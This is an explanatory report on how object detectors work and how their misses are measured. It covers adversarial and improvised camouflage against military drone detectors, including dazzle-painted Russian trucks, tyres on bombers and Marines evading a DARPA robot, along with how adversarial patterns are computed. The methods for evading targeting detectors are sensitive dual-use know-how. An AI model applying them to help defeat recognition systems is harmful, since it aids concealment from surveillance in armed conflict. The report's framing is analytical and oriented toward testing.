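# Adversarial camouflage and the limits of machine vision on the battlefield

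## How a vision system detects an object and how its misses are counted

Object detection is the branch of computer vision that deals with finding and naming things in an image. A detector is a trained model that takes in a picture and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class label such as "truck" or "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Armed forces use detectors to search camera streams for vehicles, equipment and people because they have few operators for many streams, and searching by eye for hours is exhausting.

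Adversarial camouflage is a recent kind of camouflage that covers most or all of an object with a pattern computed to make a detector fail. How much it matters compared with ordinary causes of failure, such as trees, darkness and unfamiliar paint, depends on how the detector produces the boxes that mark objects and how testers count the objects it misses.

### From pixels to a track

A still from a drone camera might be 3,840 pixels wide, with a truck that spans 60 of them. The computer processes the image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) described a detector called YOLO that is simple enough to follow by hand, and its descendants are still widely used.

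YOLO first shrinks the picture to 448 by 448 pixels, which leaves the truck about 7 pixels long, and no later step can restore the lost detail. Current detectors can handle pictures 1,280 pixels across, in which the truck would keep 20. YOLO then passes the shrunken picture through 24 convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input and records how strongly every spot matches every filter. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations such as a wheel under a dark panel. Training sets the filters, and engineers call the responses learned features.

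The network uses the features to produce candidate boxes. The original YOLO divided the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and predicted two boxes for each cell, so it produced 98 candidates for every image. Each box's confidence represents the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by how well the box fits it. The measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Multiplying a box's confidence by the probability of each class, such as "truck", gives the box a score for that class.

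Most of the 98 boxes are useless. The confidence threshold removes every box below a chosen score. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates: where several boxes of one class overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most convolutional detectors still need this step, while YOLO26 and detectors built on transformers (a different network design) learn to give one box per object and skip it. They also describe a weakness that matters for anything filmed from high up. Under a common training procedure, an object smaller than the spacing of the network's finest grid was never counted as a positive example, so the detector could learn nothing from the smallest objects. YOLO26 has a rule to correct this.

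For video, the system adds a tracker, which compares the boxes in successive frames, links those that overlap or fit a steady motion, and gives the linked boxes a single identity. Trackers usually keep a track through a few frames without a matching box, which hides brief misses. But a tracker of this kind works only from the detector's boxes, so it can't track a truck that the detector misses in every frame.

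Repeated looks also help less than they would if a detector's misses were independent. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same roof from the same angle in the same light, so whatever caused the first miss is still there for the third. If a detector instead missed 10% of trucks at random in every frame, it would miss the same truck three times running only once in a thousand. Because misses are correlated in this way, the plan in *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a solar-assisted reconnaissance robot, is to count encounters with an object as well as the frames that contain it.

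### What training puts into a detector

People draw boxes around the objects in many thousands of photographs and label each box. The network predicts the boxes and labels, a formula measures how far its predictions are from the human ones, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. Redmon and colleagues repeated this process over their full set of training images about 135 times.

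This training produces a mapping from patterns of pixels to labels. Anything that regularly appeared with a label in the photographs can become part of the mapping, including the road under a truck. The detector is not taught that a truck has an engine, or that it remains a truck after repainting. The mapping can still work on unfamiliar kinds of images. YOLO, trained on photographs, detected objects in paintings better than its rivals did, but its developers also reported that it struggled with objects in new or unusual proportions and configurations. Some newer detectors accept a typed description instead of a fixed list of classes, which widens their vocabulary, but they still learn the link between words and pixels from training data.

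In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) covered a real Peugeot 307 in film printed with a computed pattern and photographed it from a drone. One detector labelled the car a snowboard, two labelled it a cell phone and a fourth labelled it a bottle. These errors are somewhat understandable, because the car appeared as a patterned oblong with no visible wheels. The test used only 26 drone pictures, and the preprint gives no drone results for the bare car, so the overhead view itself may have caused part of the confusion.

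### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a test set contains 100 vehicles. The detector returns 120 boxes, of which 90 match a vehicle and 30 match nothing. A box usually counts as a match if its class is right and its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. Each vehicle can match only one box, as Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, set out, so a second box on the same truck is a false alarm. The example then gives:

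- recall, the share of vehicles present that the detector found: 90 / 100 = 90%
- miss rate, the share it failed to find: 10 / 100 = 10%
- precision, the share of reported boxes that are right: 90 / 120 = 75%

Recall and miss rate are fractions of the vehicles actually present, while precision is a fraction of the boxes the detector draws. Precision therefore depends on how common vehicles are in the images. If the same detector is flown over another hundred kilometres of empty forest, it draws more false boxes and its precision falls, but its recall doesn't change. Testers also can't compute an ordinary false-alarm rate, because an image has no definite number of places where a vehicle is absent, so they report false alarms per image instead. If the 30 false boxes came from 200 images, the rate is 0.15 per image. At that rate, an hour of video with 108,000 frames would produce 16,200 false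 boxes, many of them around the same bush in different frames.

Miss rates also depend on which objects the testers count. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) examines a street-scene benchmark whose most quoted result excludes pedestrians who are less than 65% visible. This can exclude even a person standing directly in front of the car. With these pedestrians excluded, the detector F2DNet had a miss rate of 8.7%, averaged over nine settings between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. Its miss rate for heavily hidden pedestrians was 32.6%.

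### Moving the threshold

The 10% miss rate in the example belongs to one threshold. With invented but typical figures, the same detector on the same 100 vehicles might behave like this:

| Confidence threshold | Found | Missed | False boxes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 | 20 | 8 | 80% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 95 | 5 | 110 | 95% | 46% |

A lower threshold finds more vehicles but also produces more false detections. Published settings vary widely. Di and colleagues used 0.25, while *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), on a detector for British mammals, reports results at 0.62 and suggests 0.75 to 0.85 for users who cannot tolerate false alarms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that developers commonly pick the threshold that gives the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision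 and recall. F1 weights a missed object and a false box equally, but it is hard to think of a military task in which the two errors are equally serious.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, quantify the trade-off between misses and false alarms with λ, the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being real, keeping it adds 1 − p expected false alarms, while dropping it adds p expected misses, equivalent to λp false alarms. The user should keep the box when λp is at least 1 − p, or when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). Someone who would accept nine false alarms to avoid a miss should keep every box with at least a 10% chance of being real.

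This works only if p is a probability, and raw confidence scores generally are not. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) reviews findings that modern networks tend to be overconfident, so boxes scored at 0.9 may be correct well under 90% of the time. Scores need to be checked against actual outcomes before they are used as probabilities.

Changing conditions can make the trade-off between misses and false alarms much worse. Taylor and colleagues chose a threshold for an unmodified standard detector that kept misses within 20% in road scenes on clear days. At night, the same threshold missed 28 to 36% of objects. Lowering it brought misses back to the target but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. I doubt any operator could work with that many. If the scores of real objects have fallen into the same range as those of the background, every threshold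 will produce too many misses or too many false alarms.

### Why average precision can hide misses

Research papers mostly report average precision (AP). To compute it, testers sweep the confidence threshold from high to low, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. In AP50, a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. A stricter version averages the results over IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.95. AP is convenient for comparing detectors because nobody has to choose a confidence threshold first, but a deployed system runs at only one.

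As *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out, average precision (AP) depends on the order of the scores, not their size. If a detector gives 100 vehicles scores between 0.4 and 0.9, and no false box scores above 0.1, AP is 100%. If new paint then lowers the scores of 15 vehicles to 0.2, AP stays at 100% because they still rank above every false box. With a threshold of 0.25, however, the detector now discards those 15 vehicles, and its miss rate rises from zero to 15%.

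Real photographs of the wrapped Peugeot show something close to this. For the detector YOLOv5, Di and colleagues measured a fall in AP50 of only 98.80% to 94.06%, while the miss rate more than quadrupled, from 3.87% to 17.00%. For YOLOv8, the strict AP rose slightly, from 87.85% to 88.40%, while the miss rate rose from 4.66% to 10.50%. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so AP50, the area under the precision-recall curve, cannot be much larger than the highest recall the detector reaches. YOLOv5's AP50 of 94% with 17% of cars missed therefore suggests that many of the missed cars did get a box, but with a score too low to be kept.

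AP can also fall when a detector misses fewer objects. In the same test, both AP50 and the miss rate fell for two of the six detectors. Small differences deserve little weight, though, because the researchers photographed the bare and the wrapped car about a week apart and the preprint has not been peer-reviewed.

Choosing between detectors raises the same difficulty. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), the model with the best strict AP missed 46 of 1,511 apples and produced 920 false boxes at a threshold of 0.05. Another model missed 66 and produced 745. Whether finding 20 more apples justifies 175 more false boxes depends on how serious a missed apple is, which AP does not measure. A buyer who wants to know how many vehicles a system will miss needs the miss rate and the number of false alarms per image, both measured at the threshold the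 system will use.

### Three causes of a miss

When a vision system misses a truck, it produces either no box or a box with the wrong label, whatever the cause. People tend to confuse three causes that need different remedies.

One kind of camouflage uses a pattern computed against the detector. An opponent runs an optimisation program that alters the pattern until the detector's scores drop. Because the pattern is fitted to what one model or group of models has learned, it may do little against a different model. The opponent can compute a new pattern when the defender changes detectors.

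A detector can also miss an object whose appearance is absent from its training data, or out of distribution. A tarpaulin, a home-made cage of metal and netting, or an odd colour scheme can be enough, without any computation or intent. In principle, a fairly direct remedy is to photograph such vehicles and add the images to the training set.

The third is clutter, which is everything in the scene that resembles, covers or distracts from the object. The truck may be ordinary but half hidden behind a tree. Feifel and colleagues distinguish people hidden by their surroundings from people hidden by other people, and the same distinction would apply to vehicles hidden by branches and vehicles hidden by others in a tightly parked column. More training examples may help, but they cannot reveal the hidden parts of an object, which a second viewpoint sometimes can. Measuring clutter is a separate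 research problem.

To identify why a detector misses a patterned vehicle, a tester needs to test the same vehicle in an arbitrary pattern of similar colours, to check whether the computed design matters, and on open ground, to rule out the effect of clutter. Di and colleagues compared a wrapped car with a bare one but did not test an arbitrary pattern, so some of the extra misses may be due only to the car's unusual appearance. Their pattern was computed against YOLOv3, and the rise in misses shrank from 13 percentage points for YOLOv5 to 6 for YOLOv8 and 3 for YOLO11. This decline is equally consistent with the pattern being tuned to an older, related model and with newer detectors being better at recognising unusual-looking cars.

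The causes can also combine. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) presents a method that edits pictures of vehicles to give them a pattern designed both to fool the detector and to resemble nearby grass, trees or buildings.

### The older kinds of camouflage

Zoologists and soldiers studied camouflage long before machine detectors existed, and its classical forms targeted the eye and brain. *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* collects the standard definitions. Background matching means sharing the colour, lightness and pattern of the surroundings. Disruptive coloration uses markings that create false edges and so hide the true outline. *Efficiency Analysis of Disruptive Color in Military Camouflage Patterns* treats the two as separate principles and notes that most research on patterns for military targets has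 followed background matching.

In imitation, which biologists call masquerade, the observer detects the animal but takes it for something else, as when a bird passes over a caterpillar that looks like a twig. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* separates hiding from masquerade by whether the observer detects the animal. Roughly the same distinction applies to a detector's results. A truck with no box is hidden, while a truck labelled as a shed has been found but misnamed. Both are misses in a count of trucks, but the second leaves a box that a human checker could still look at.

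Dazzle paint, used on warships in both world wars, consists of bold, contrasting shapes that are often conspicuous and aren't meant to hide the target. *Motion dazzle and camouflage as distinct anti-predator defenses* (Stevens, Searle and colleagues, 2011) describes its purported effect as making it harder for an observer to judge a moving target's speed and direction. A detector that works on single frames doesn't estimate either, so dazzle can't disrupt it in this way. If bold shapes on a truck do cause misses, the likelier explanation is that few trucks in the training photographs looked like that. For now, this report therefore classes the dazzle paint on some Russian trucks as an unfamiliar appearance, and would class it as a computed pattern only if there were evidence that the shapes were designed that way.

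## What armies have tried against machine vision, and what a test should cover

Pictures of Russian army trucks in dazzle paint began to spread on social media around June 2026. The paint is one of several improvised methods that soldiers have used against machine vision, along with old tyres, a cardboard box and a fir tree. There is much less evidence on whether these methods worked than on what people did and why they probably did it.

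### Striped trucks on the supply roads

The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks painted in two designs, roughly straight zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres. It isn't clear whether the painters applied white over a black coat or directly onto the standard dark green.

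The trucks use roads that became much more dangerous that spring, when Ukraine stepped up what the broadcaster RFE/RL calls a "middle strike" campaign of drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of these drones is the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene aircraft that destroys itself when it strikes. RFE/RL says it reportedly costs $6,000. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian article that draws on the Telegraph, puts the price at about $4,600 and describes targeting software trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. It also reports that strikes at these distances quadrupled between February and May.

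The Hornet's operator reportedly picks an object, which the software may already have flagged, and the drone then flies into it without further steering. One person could therefore oversee several drones at once. Some experts believe the Hornet can also find and strike a target on its own. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's military technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike and that AI may help with parts of the process.

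Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the drone's data would "certainly have an effect on the performance of the detector". Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the paint makes the vehicles look unlike the detector's training data, but that any one paint job would soon stop working. Both men were reasoning from how detectors learn and did not report any test on a striped truck.

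The photographs are good evidence that the trucks exist. Outsiders inferred the purpose of the paint, and none of the coverage quotes a Russian who ordered or applied it. The inference is strong, though, because paint this conspicuous makes little sense as a way to hide from people.

Later reports add little about the effect. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation of a July article in The Economist, mentions that some Russian drones now also have dazzle paint, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. In the same article, a Brave1 spokesman conceded that the Russians were adapting and claimed that Ukraine was adapting faster, but he gave no figures.

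As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of the truck paint's effect, either as a detector's miss rates on striped and plain trucks or as loss rates for the two kinds of truck. Vesti.bg cites the monitoring group Tochnyi's count of 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but the count does not separate the vehicles by paint.

Secondhand accounts can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. RFE/RL wrote that zebra patterns "may be able to" mislead some systems. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a summary of that article by Humphreys' own UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, changed this to "Experts confirm that such Zebra patterns are capable of" doing so. The summary cites no measurement to support the stronger wording.

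### Why unfamiliar paint can work without any computation

A detector has probably learned to link Russian army trucks with features such as dark green paint and the letter "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles.

Stripes interfere with these learned links by adding strong edges across doors and bonnets, where the trucks in the training photographs have smooth panels. They also break up useful contrasts, such as a dark tyre below a lighter body, which may be why the painters covered the wheels too. The detector's early filters respond to the stripes, so its later layers receive a combination of responses that never occurred with the label "truck" during training. That can push the truck's confidence score below the threshold.

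The painter can do this without a computer or access to the detector, by guessing what the training photographs looked like and making the truck look different. Infobae compares the trucks with a plastic turtle that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology patterned in 2017 so that a computer classified it as a rifle. They designed that pattern to exploit the weaknesses of machine vision, but nothing published so far indicates that anyone computed the stripes on the trucks.

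A detector may still find a vehicle that looks unfamiliar. Training leaves a detector's output on unfamiliar images largely to chance. A striped KAMAZ still has the proportions of a truck, casts a truck's shadow and drives on a road. A detector that relies on those features may find it easily, much as YOLO, trained on photographs, could still find objects in paintings. Two detectors trained on different photographs can therefore give different results on the same striped truck, and only a test will show which one misses it.

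Developers also have a reason to keep military detectors narrow. De Cubber gives the example of a detector trained on military buses, whose developers would not want it to flag school buses. Civilian and military trucks share the roads behind the Russian front, so a detector that flags anything shaped like a truck will flag many civilian ones. Relying on green paint and "Z" markings reduces these false alarms but makes the detector easier to evade with a new coat of paint.

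### Tyres on bombers

Russian ground crews began laying old tyres on parked bombers and strike aircraft around August 2023. A satellite image from 28 August shows a Tu-95MS bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage. The War Zone suggested at the time that the crews wanted to confuse missiles and drones that use image matching, in which a weapon compares its camera view with a stored picture of the target. Image matching does not require a trained detector, but tyres could plausibly disrupt both methods because they put dark rings on surfaces that are bare in the reference pictures.

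The War Zone now treats this explanation as confirmed by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. In a September 2024 panel discussion, transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, she called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty" recognising an aircraft from above.

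Moore was arguing that military users should be able to label new images and retrain models themselves, and she used the tyres to illustrate the problem. She did not name a model, give an error rate or mention Russia in that passage. Because she was in a position to know, her remark is decent evidence that tyres can confuse some models. It is weaker evidence of what the Russian crews intended, and it does not show whether any weapon has missed an aircraft because of tyres.

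Russian forces have also tried to produce false detections. According to RFE/RL, they painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on their bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

Only one of these field cases includes a count of detections. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, described it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, drawing on the recollections of Phil Root, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes the book and adds an interview with Scharre.

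DARPA was developing a system to warn infantry squads of people approaching in cities. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, the developers turned the test into a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected. The robot stood in the middle of a roundabout, according to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and walked behind it. Root recalled that none of the eight Marines was detected.

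Scharre attributes the result to distributional shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it later receives. That explanation fits the somersaults best, since the detector had learned to recognize people walking. The box is closer to clutter, because it covered nearly everything that could identify a person. The Marine with the fir tree was imitating part of the scenery. Training images of people somersaulting might fix the somersault problem, but they would not help when the camera can see only cardboard. A tracker or a guard might still have noticed that the box was moving.

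The sample is also small, with eight misses in eight approaches. If the approaches were independent, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a detector that catches up to 31% of such attempts. But the two pairs each moved together, so there were at most six separate approaches, which raises that limit to at least 39%.

The more serious gap is that the account doesn't give the share of ordinary walkers the system detected that day, or the number of false alarms it raised. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how many of the misses were due to the tricks and how many to a weak detector. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The account is only anecdotal evidence about current detectors, but it is more useful as evidence about opponents, because the Marines needed only a day to find several ways past the system without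 a technical attack.

### What the defender can do about the paint

The obvious way to counter an unfamiliar pattern is to retrain the detector on it. Humphreys estimates that this would take thousands of images of vehicles in dazzle paint, and that the Russians could then change the pattern, so the detector would need retraining again. Those images are hard to collect while few trucks have stripes. Infobae notes that once striped trucks are common, they will start to appear in the training data anyway. The paint therefore probably works best while only a small part of the fleet has it.

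The outcome also depends on which side can adapt faster. Moore complained of a process in which retraining takes six months and the opponent puts something else on the wings the next day. At the same event, Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, cited a colleague's view that Russian tactics change every week.

Suppose that painters give the trucks a new pattern every 12 weeks and that the detector misses each one until its developers retrain it. If retraining takes 26 weeks, the detector never catches up, but if it takes three weeks, the trucks have an advantage only a quarter of the time. This assumes that learning one pattern doesn't help the detector with the next, which may be too pessimistic.

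The War Zone raises a second possibility, that developers could train a drone to target the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so the drone could treat any striped vehicle as hostile. This would work as long as only working military trucks carried the stripes, but the Russians could then paint them on wrecks or plywood and cheaply draw $5,000 drones onto worthless targets. If civilian vehicles ended up with similar patterns, drones could attack them too, which would be a much worse mistake.

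The most common objection to the paint is that people can still see the trucks. Fast Company (2026) predicts that the paint will fail because an operator watching the video will spot a striped truck more easily than a green one and can attack it manually. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, also expects little effect on a human operator and adds that an operator with a thermal camera might not notice the paint. As Infobae reports, people still fly most combat drones remotely.

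This objection is convincing when a person does the searching. If a detector searches and a person only reviews the objects it flags, the person never sees a truck the detector missed. The War Zone similarly suggests that the paint is meant for the search phase of an attack. Brave1 says that a human authorises every strike, which is reassuring about false alarms but does not help find missed trucks. The more drones each operator oversees, the more the search depends on the detector.

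### What the dazzle ships can teach a tester

The British Admiralty tried to find out in 1918 whether dazzle paint protected ships. It had far more data than anyone has published on the Russian trucks, but the answer was still unclear.

On 15 April 1918 the First Lord, the minister responsible for the navy, wrote that it was hardly possible to judge the value of dazzle painting, according to Warshipsresearch's *British Committee of Dazzle-Painting appointed in April 1918* (2026). He wanted a small standing committee to examine the results every month. A document from the same spring, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, records a week in which submarines sank 28 ships and attacked another 19 without success. The speaker in that document thought something must be worrying the submarine crews, but said only that "it may be painting and it may not".

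Fast Company gives these figures from the Admiralty's analysis later that year:

| | Dazzle-painted ships | Other ships |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings in which the ship was attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Torpedoed ships hit amidships | 41% | 52% |

The first row counts against the paint, since submarines attacked the painted ships more often. The other two rows favour it, because fewer of the painted ships sank when hit and fewer were hit in the middle, where a submarine commander would normally aim.

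To work out whether dazzle saved ships, we need to multiply the share of sailings attacked by the share of attacks that hit and the share of hit ships that sank. The table doesn't give the share of attacks that hit, which is what the paint was supposed to change. If attacks on both groups hit equally often, losses were almost the same, in a ratio of 0.63 for painted ships to 0.60 for the others. If dazzle turned one hit in ten into a miss, the painted ships had slightly lower losses, at 0.57 to 0.60.

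The two groups may have differed in more than paint. If the painted ships were larger, for example, they may have survived torpedoes better for that reason alone. *Dazzle camouflage* (Lovell et al., 2024) notes that nobody ran a controlled comparison under battle conditions. The yearly totals don't show whether dazzle worked either. Submarines sank, damaged or captured 1,523 Allied ships in 1916, 3,725 in 1917, when dazzle was introduced, and 1,649 in 1918. But submarine activity tripled in 1917, and historians usually credit the fall in 1918 to convoys.

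Fast Company reports that 78 unpainted American merchant ships above 2,500 tons were sunk between March and November 1918, against 18 painted ones. It calls this a cleaner signal, but the comparison shows very little without the number of ships or voyages in each group. If just over four times as many unpainted ships were at sea, the figures would show no benefit from the paint.

*Naval Camouflage of W.W. I*, a short page about a 1919 magazine article, states that an Admiralty committee had concluded by September 1918 that dazzle made no difference, although it raised the crews' morale. It also mentions that only one surviving log entry records a U-boat captain admitting that the paint confused him. The page is a weak source, but the committee's conclusion fits the First Lord's doubts and the near-equal losses calculated above.

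Later research on perception found that distant ships seem to travel along the horizon whether or not they have stripes, an illusion called the horizon effect. Fast Company says simulations have confirmed that dazzle paint makes people misjudge a ship's heading through this illusion, but Popular Science's *The illusory reality of WWI dazzle camouflage, re-examined* reports similar misjudgements with ships in a single plain colour. An experiment without plain ships would have credited the paint with an illusion it did not cause. Dazzle paint may still have protected fast, distant ships, according to a study described in Cosmos' *Was WWI dazzle battleship camouflage actually effective?*

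Counts of wrecked trucks in Ukraine have the same problems. A useful comparison would need the number of striped and plain trucks on the same roads and the number of times a drone flew over each kind without attacking. Commanders may also send the striped trucks down the most dangerous roads, which would make the paint look harmful even if it helped. A controlled test of a detector avoids most of these problems because the tester can photograph the same truck on the same road with and without the paint.

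### What to assume about the opponent

A test result applies only to the kind of opponent the tester had in mind. Security engineers call an explicit description of that opponent a threat model, and the field cases suggest what one should contain.

The tester first has to decide what the opponent knows. The truck painters may know only that detectors learn from photographs of ordinary trucks. The Marines knew more, since they had supplied the training data. An opponent who can try patterns on the detector and observe the results has black-box access. One who recovers a crashed drone and extracts the model has white-box access, meaning access to the model's inner workings, and can compute a pattern against it. Arbitrary stripes are enough to represent the least informed opponent, but the test also needs computed patterns to represent the others.

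A test should also account for which surfaces an opponent can change. Russian painters covered the trucks down to the tyres, while the crews at Engels-2 changed only the upper surfaces of the bomber, which are visible to a weapon overhead. Testing with roadside photographs of a truck gives little evidence of how well a drone would recognise it from above. Opponents can also add objects such as tarpaulins, cages and branches, and people can change how they move.

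Some of the test patterns should be new to the developers, because vehicle paint can change quickly. Two distinct truck designs appeared within a short time. If the developers have already trained the detector on both, a good result on those two is little evidence that it will recognize a third. The tester should also ask how many weeks the developers need to train the detector on a new pattern.

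The tester also needs to establish which sensors and people are observing at each stage. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, described a Ukrainian drone that used no sophisticated machine learning. A pilot chose the target, and the drone locked onto a patch of pixels and kept it centred until impact. Such a system never learned what trucks look like, so unfamiliar paint can't make a truck out of distribution for it, and bold stripes might even make the patch easier to follow. If a detector does the searching, the tester needs to count its misses before any human review, because the reviewer sees only what the detector reports.

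Finally, the opponent may want an object to be missed, to be mistaken for something else or to draw fire onto an empty spot. The miss rate measures success at the first aim. For the second, the tester also has to record wrong labels, since a military truck labelled as civilian may be as safe as one the detector misses. For decoys such as the painted aircraft outlines, the tester has to count false alarms on scenes that contain decoys and no real targets. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on another. For instance, lowering the confidence threshold may help the detector find some striped trucks it had missed, but also make it mistake more painted outlines for aircraft.

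For a drone that searches supply roads, the threat model might describe an opponent who has never had access to the detector, can paint every outer surface, changes the pattern every month and wants to hide trucks from a single daylight camera. The test would then need overhead pictures of the same trucks in plain green and in several patterns new to the developers, and it would need to count misses at the threshold the drone will use. Passing that test would not be enough if the opponent might have recovered a drone.

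## How adversarial patterns work and how they are computed

The people who painted stripes on Russian trucks had to guess what would confuse a detector. An opponent with access to a detector can use a computer to search for a pattern that does. The program measures how each point of a pattern affects the detector's scores, changes the pattern slightly to lower them, and repeats this thousands of times. In one simulation, a detector found a truck in three out of four pictures without such a pattern, but in only one out of a hundred with it. Researchers still disagree about why trained models have this weakness, which matters in practice because each explanation suggests a different remedy.

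### How small changes add up to a large error

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make a network misclassify an image by altering the image in a way people can hardly perceive. They searched for the change that most increased the network's error. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different images.

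A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that needs little more than multiplication and addition. Suppose a very simple model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A picture of a truck has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. The model gives the picture a total of 1.5, which converts to a confidence of 0.82.

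An opponent now darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.02. That is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which most people would not notice. Each change lowers the total by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. But all 10,000 changes lower it, so the total falls by 2.0, to −0.5, and the confidence falls to 0.38. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the model no longer detects the truck.

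In general, the total falls by the size of the shift multiplied by the average size of a weight and the number of pixels. Random changes of the same size are nearly harmless, because about half of them raise the total and half lower it. In the example, they would typically move it by about 0.02, a hundredth as much as the computed pattern does. A model can therefore classify grainy images well and still be vulnerable to a computed pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise doesn't help much. A network trained on handwritten digits with noise added still misclassified 86 to 90% of the digits they had altered on purpose, about as many as a network trained without noise.

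A deep network is more complicated than a single sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that its usual building blocks make it behave almost like one for small changes to its input. They used this idea to build a quick attack called the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases it. When the shift was a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves digits readable to people, a simple linear model's error rate in distinguishing 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A network with several layers misclassified 89.4% of its altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

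The same sum explains why a patch can work even when it covers only part of an object. If the opponent can alter only 1,000 of the 10,000 pixels but can shift each by 0.2, the total again falls by 2.0. Paint and printed film can shift a pixel by much more. Larger shifts make the pattern visible to people but let it cover less area.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear argument's main assumption, that a network behaves like a single sum around a picture. If it did, the original and the altered picture would fall within the same linear region, a range of inputs over which the network follows one fixed sum. They fell in different regions, and the network switched from one sum to another more often along the harmful direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption. The fast method still finds harmful changes, though,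 so a rough resemblance to a sum seems to be enough for an attacker, even if it isn't the whole reason the weakness exists.

If the linear argument is right, less linear models should resist these attacks better. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that some strongly nonlinear models do, but they also pointed out that engineers choose nearly linear building blocks because these make networks easier to train.

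### Other explanations and the cures they suggest

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial attacks work because training images contain many faint patterns that help to predict the label but mean nothing to people. Training rewards a model for using anything predictive, so the model learns these patterns along with wheels and windows. Ilyas and colleagues call the faint patterns non-robust features because a small change to the picture can erase or replace them. On this account, an attack removes the faint signs of a truck and adds those of something else.

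Their most surprising evidence came from pictures with the wrong labels. They altered each picture until a model misclassified it, gave it the model's wrong label, and trained a new model on the result. A person might see obvious dogs labelled as cats in the training set. The new model still classified ordinary photographs well, so the faint patterns must have carried some real information about the classes. In the opposite experiment, they built a training set that kept only the robust features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that only this set gave a normally trained model any real resistance to attack. This suggests a defence that stops models from learning the faint patterns. Since those patterns help with ordinary pictures, the defence would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

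Researchers disagree about how widely this result applies and what it means. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some attacks exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than predictive patterns. A defender should be able to remove such a blind spot by replacing the detector, but not a weakness that comes from training images the old and new detectors share. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the faint patterns are generally useful, arguing that if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone.

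Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) offer an explanation more directly relevant to paint in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They showed image classifiers pictures in which texture and shape disagreed. When they gave a photograph of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, a standard network called ResNet-50 rated "Indian elephant" highest, at 63.9%. Its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan, and every kind of cat scored close to zero. People shown such pictures relied much more on shape.

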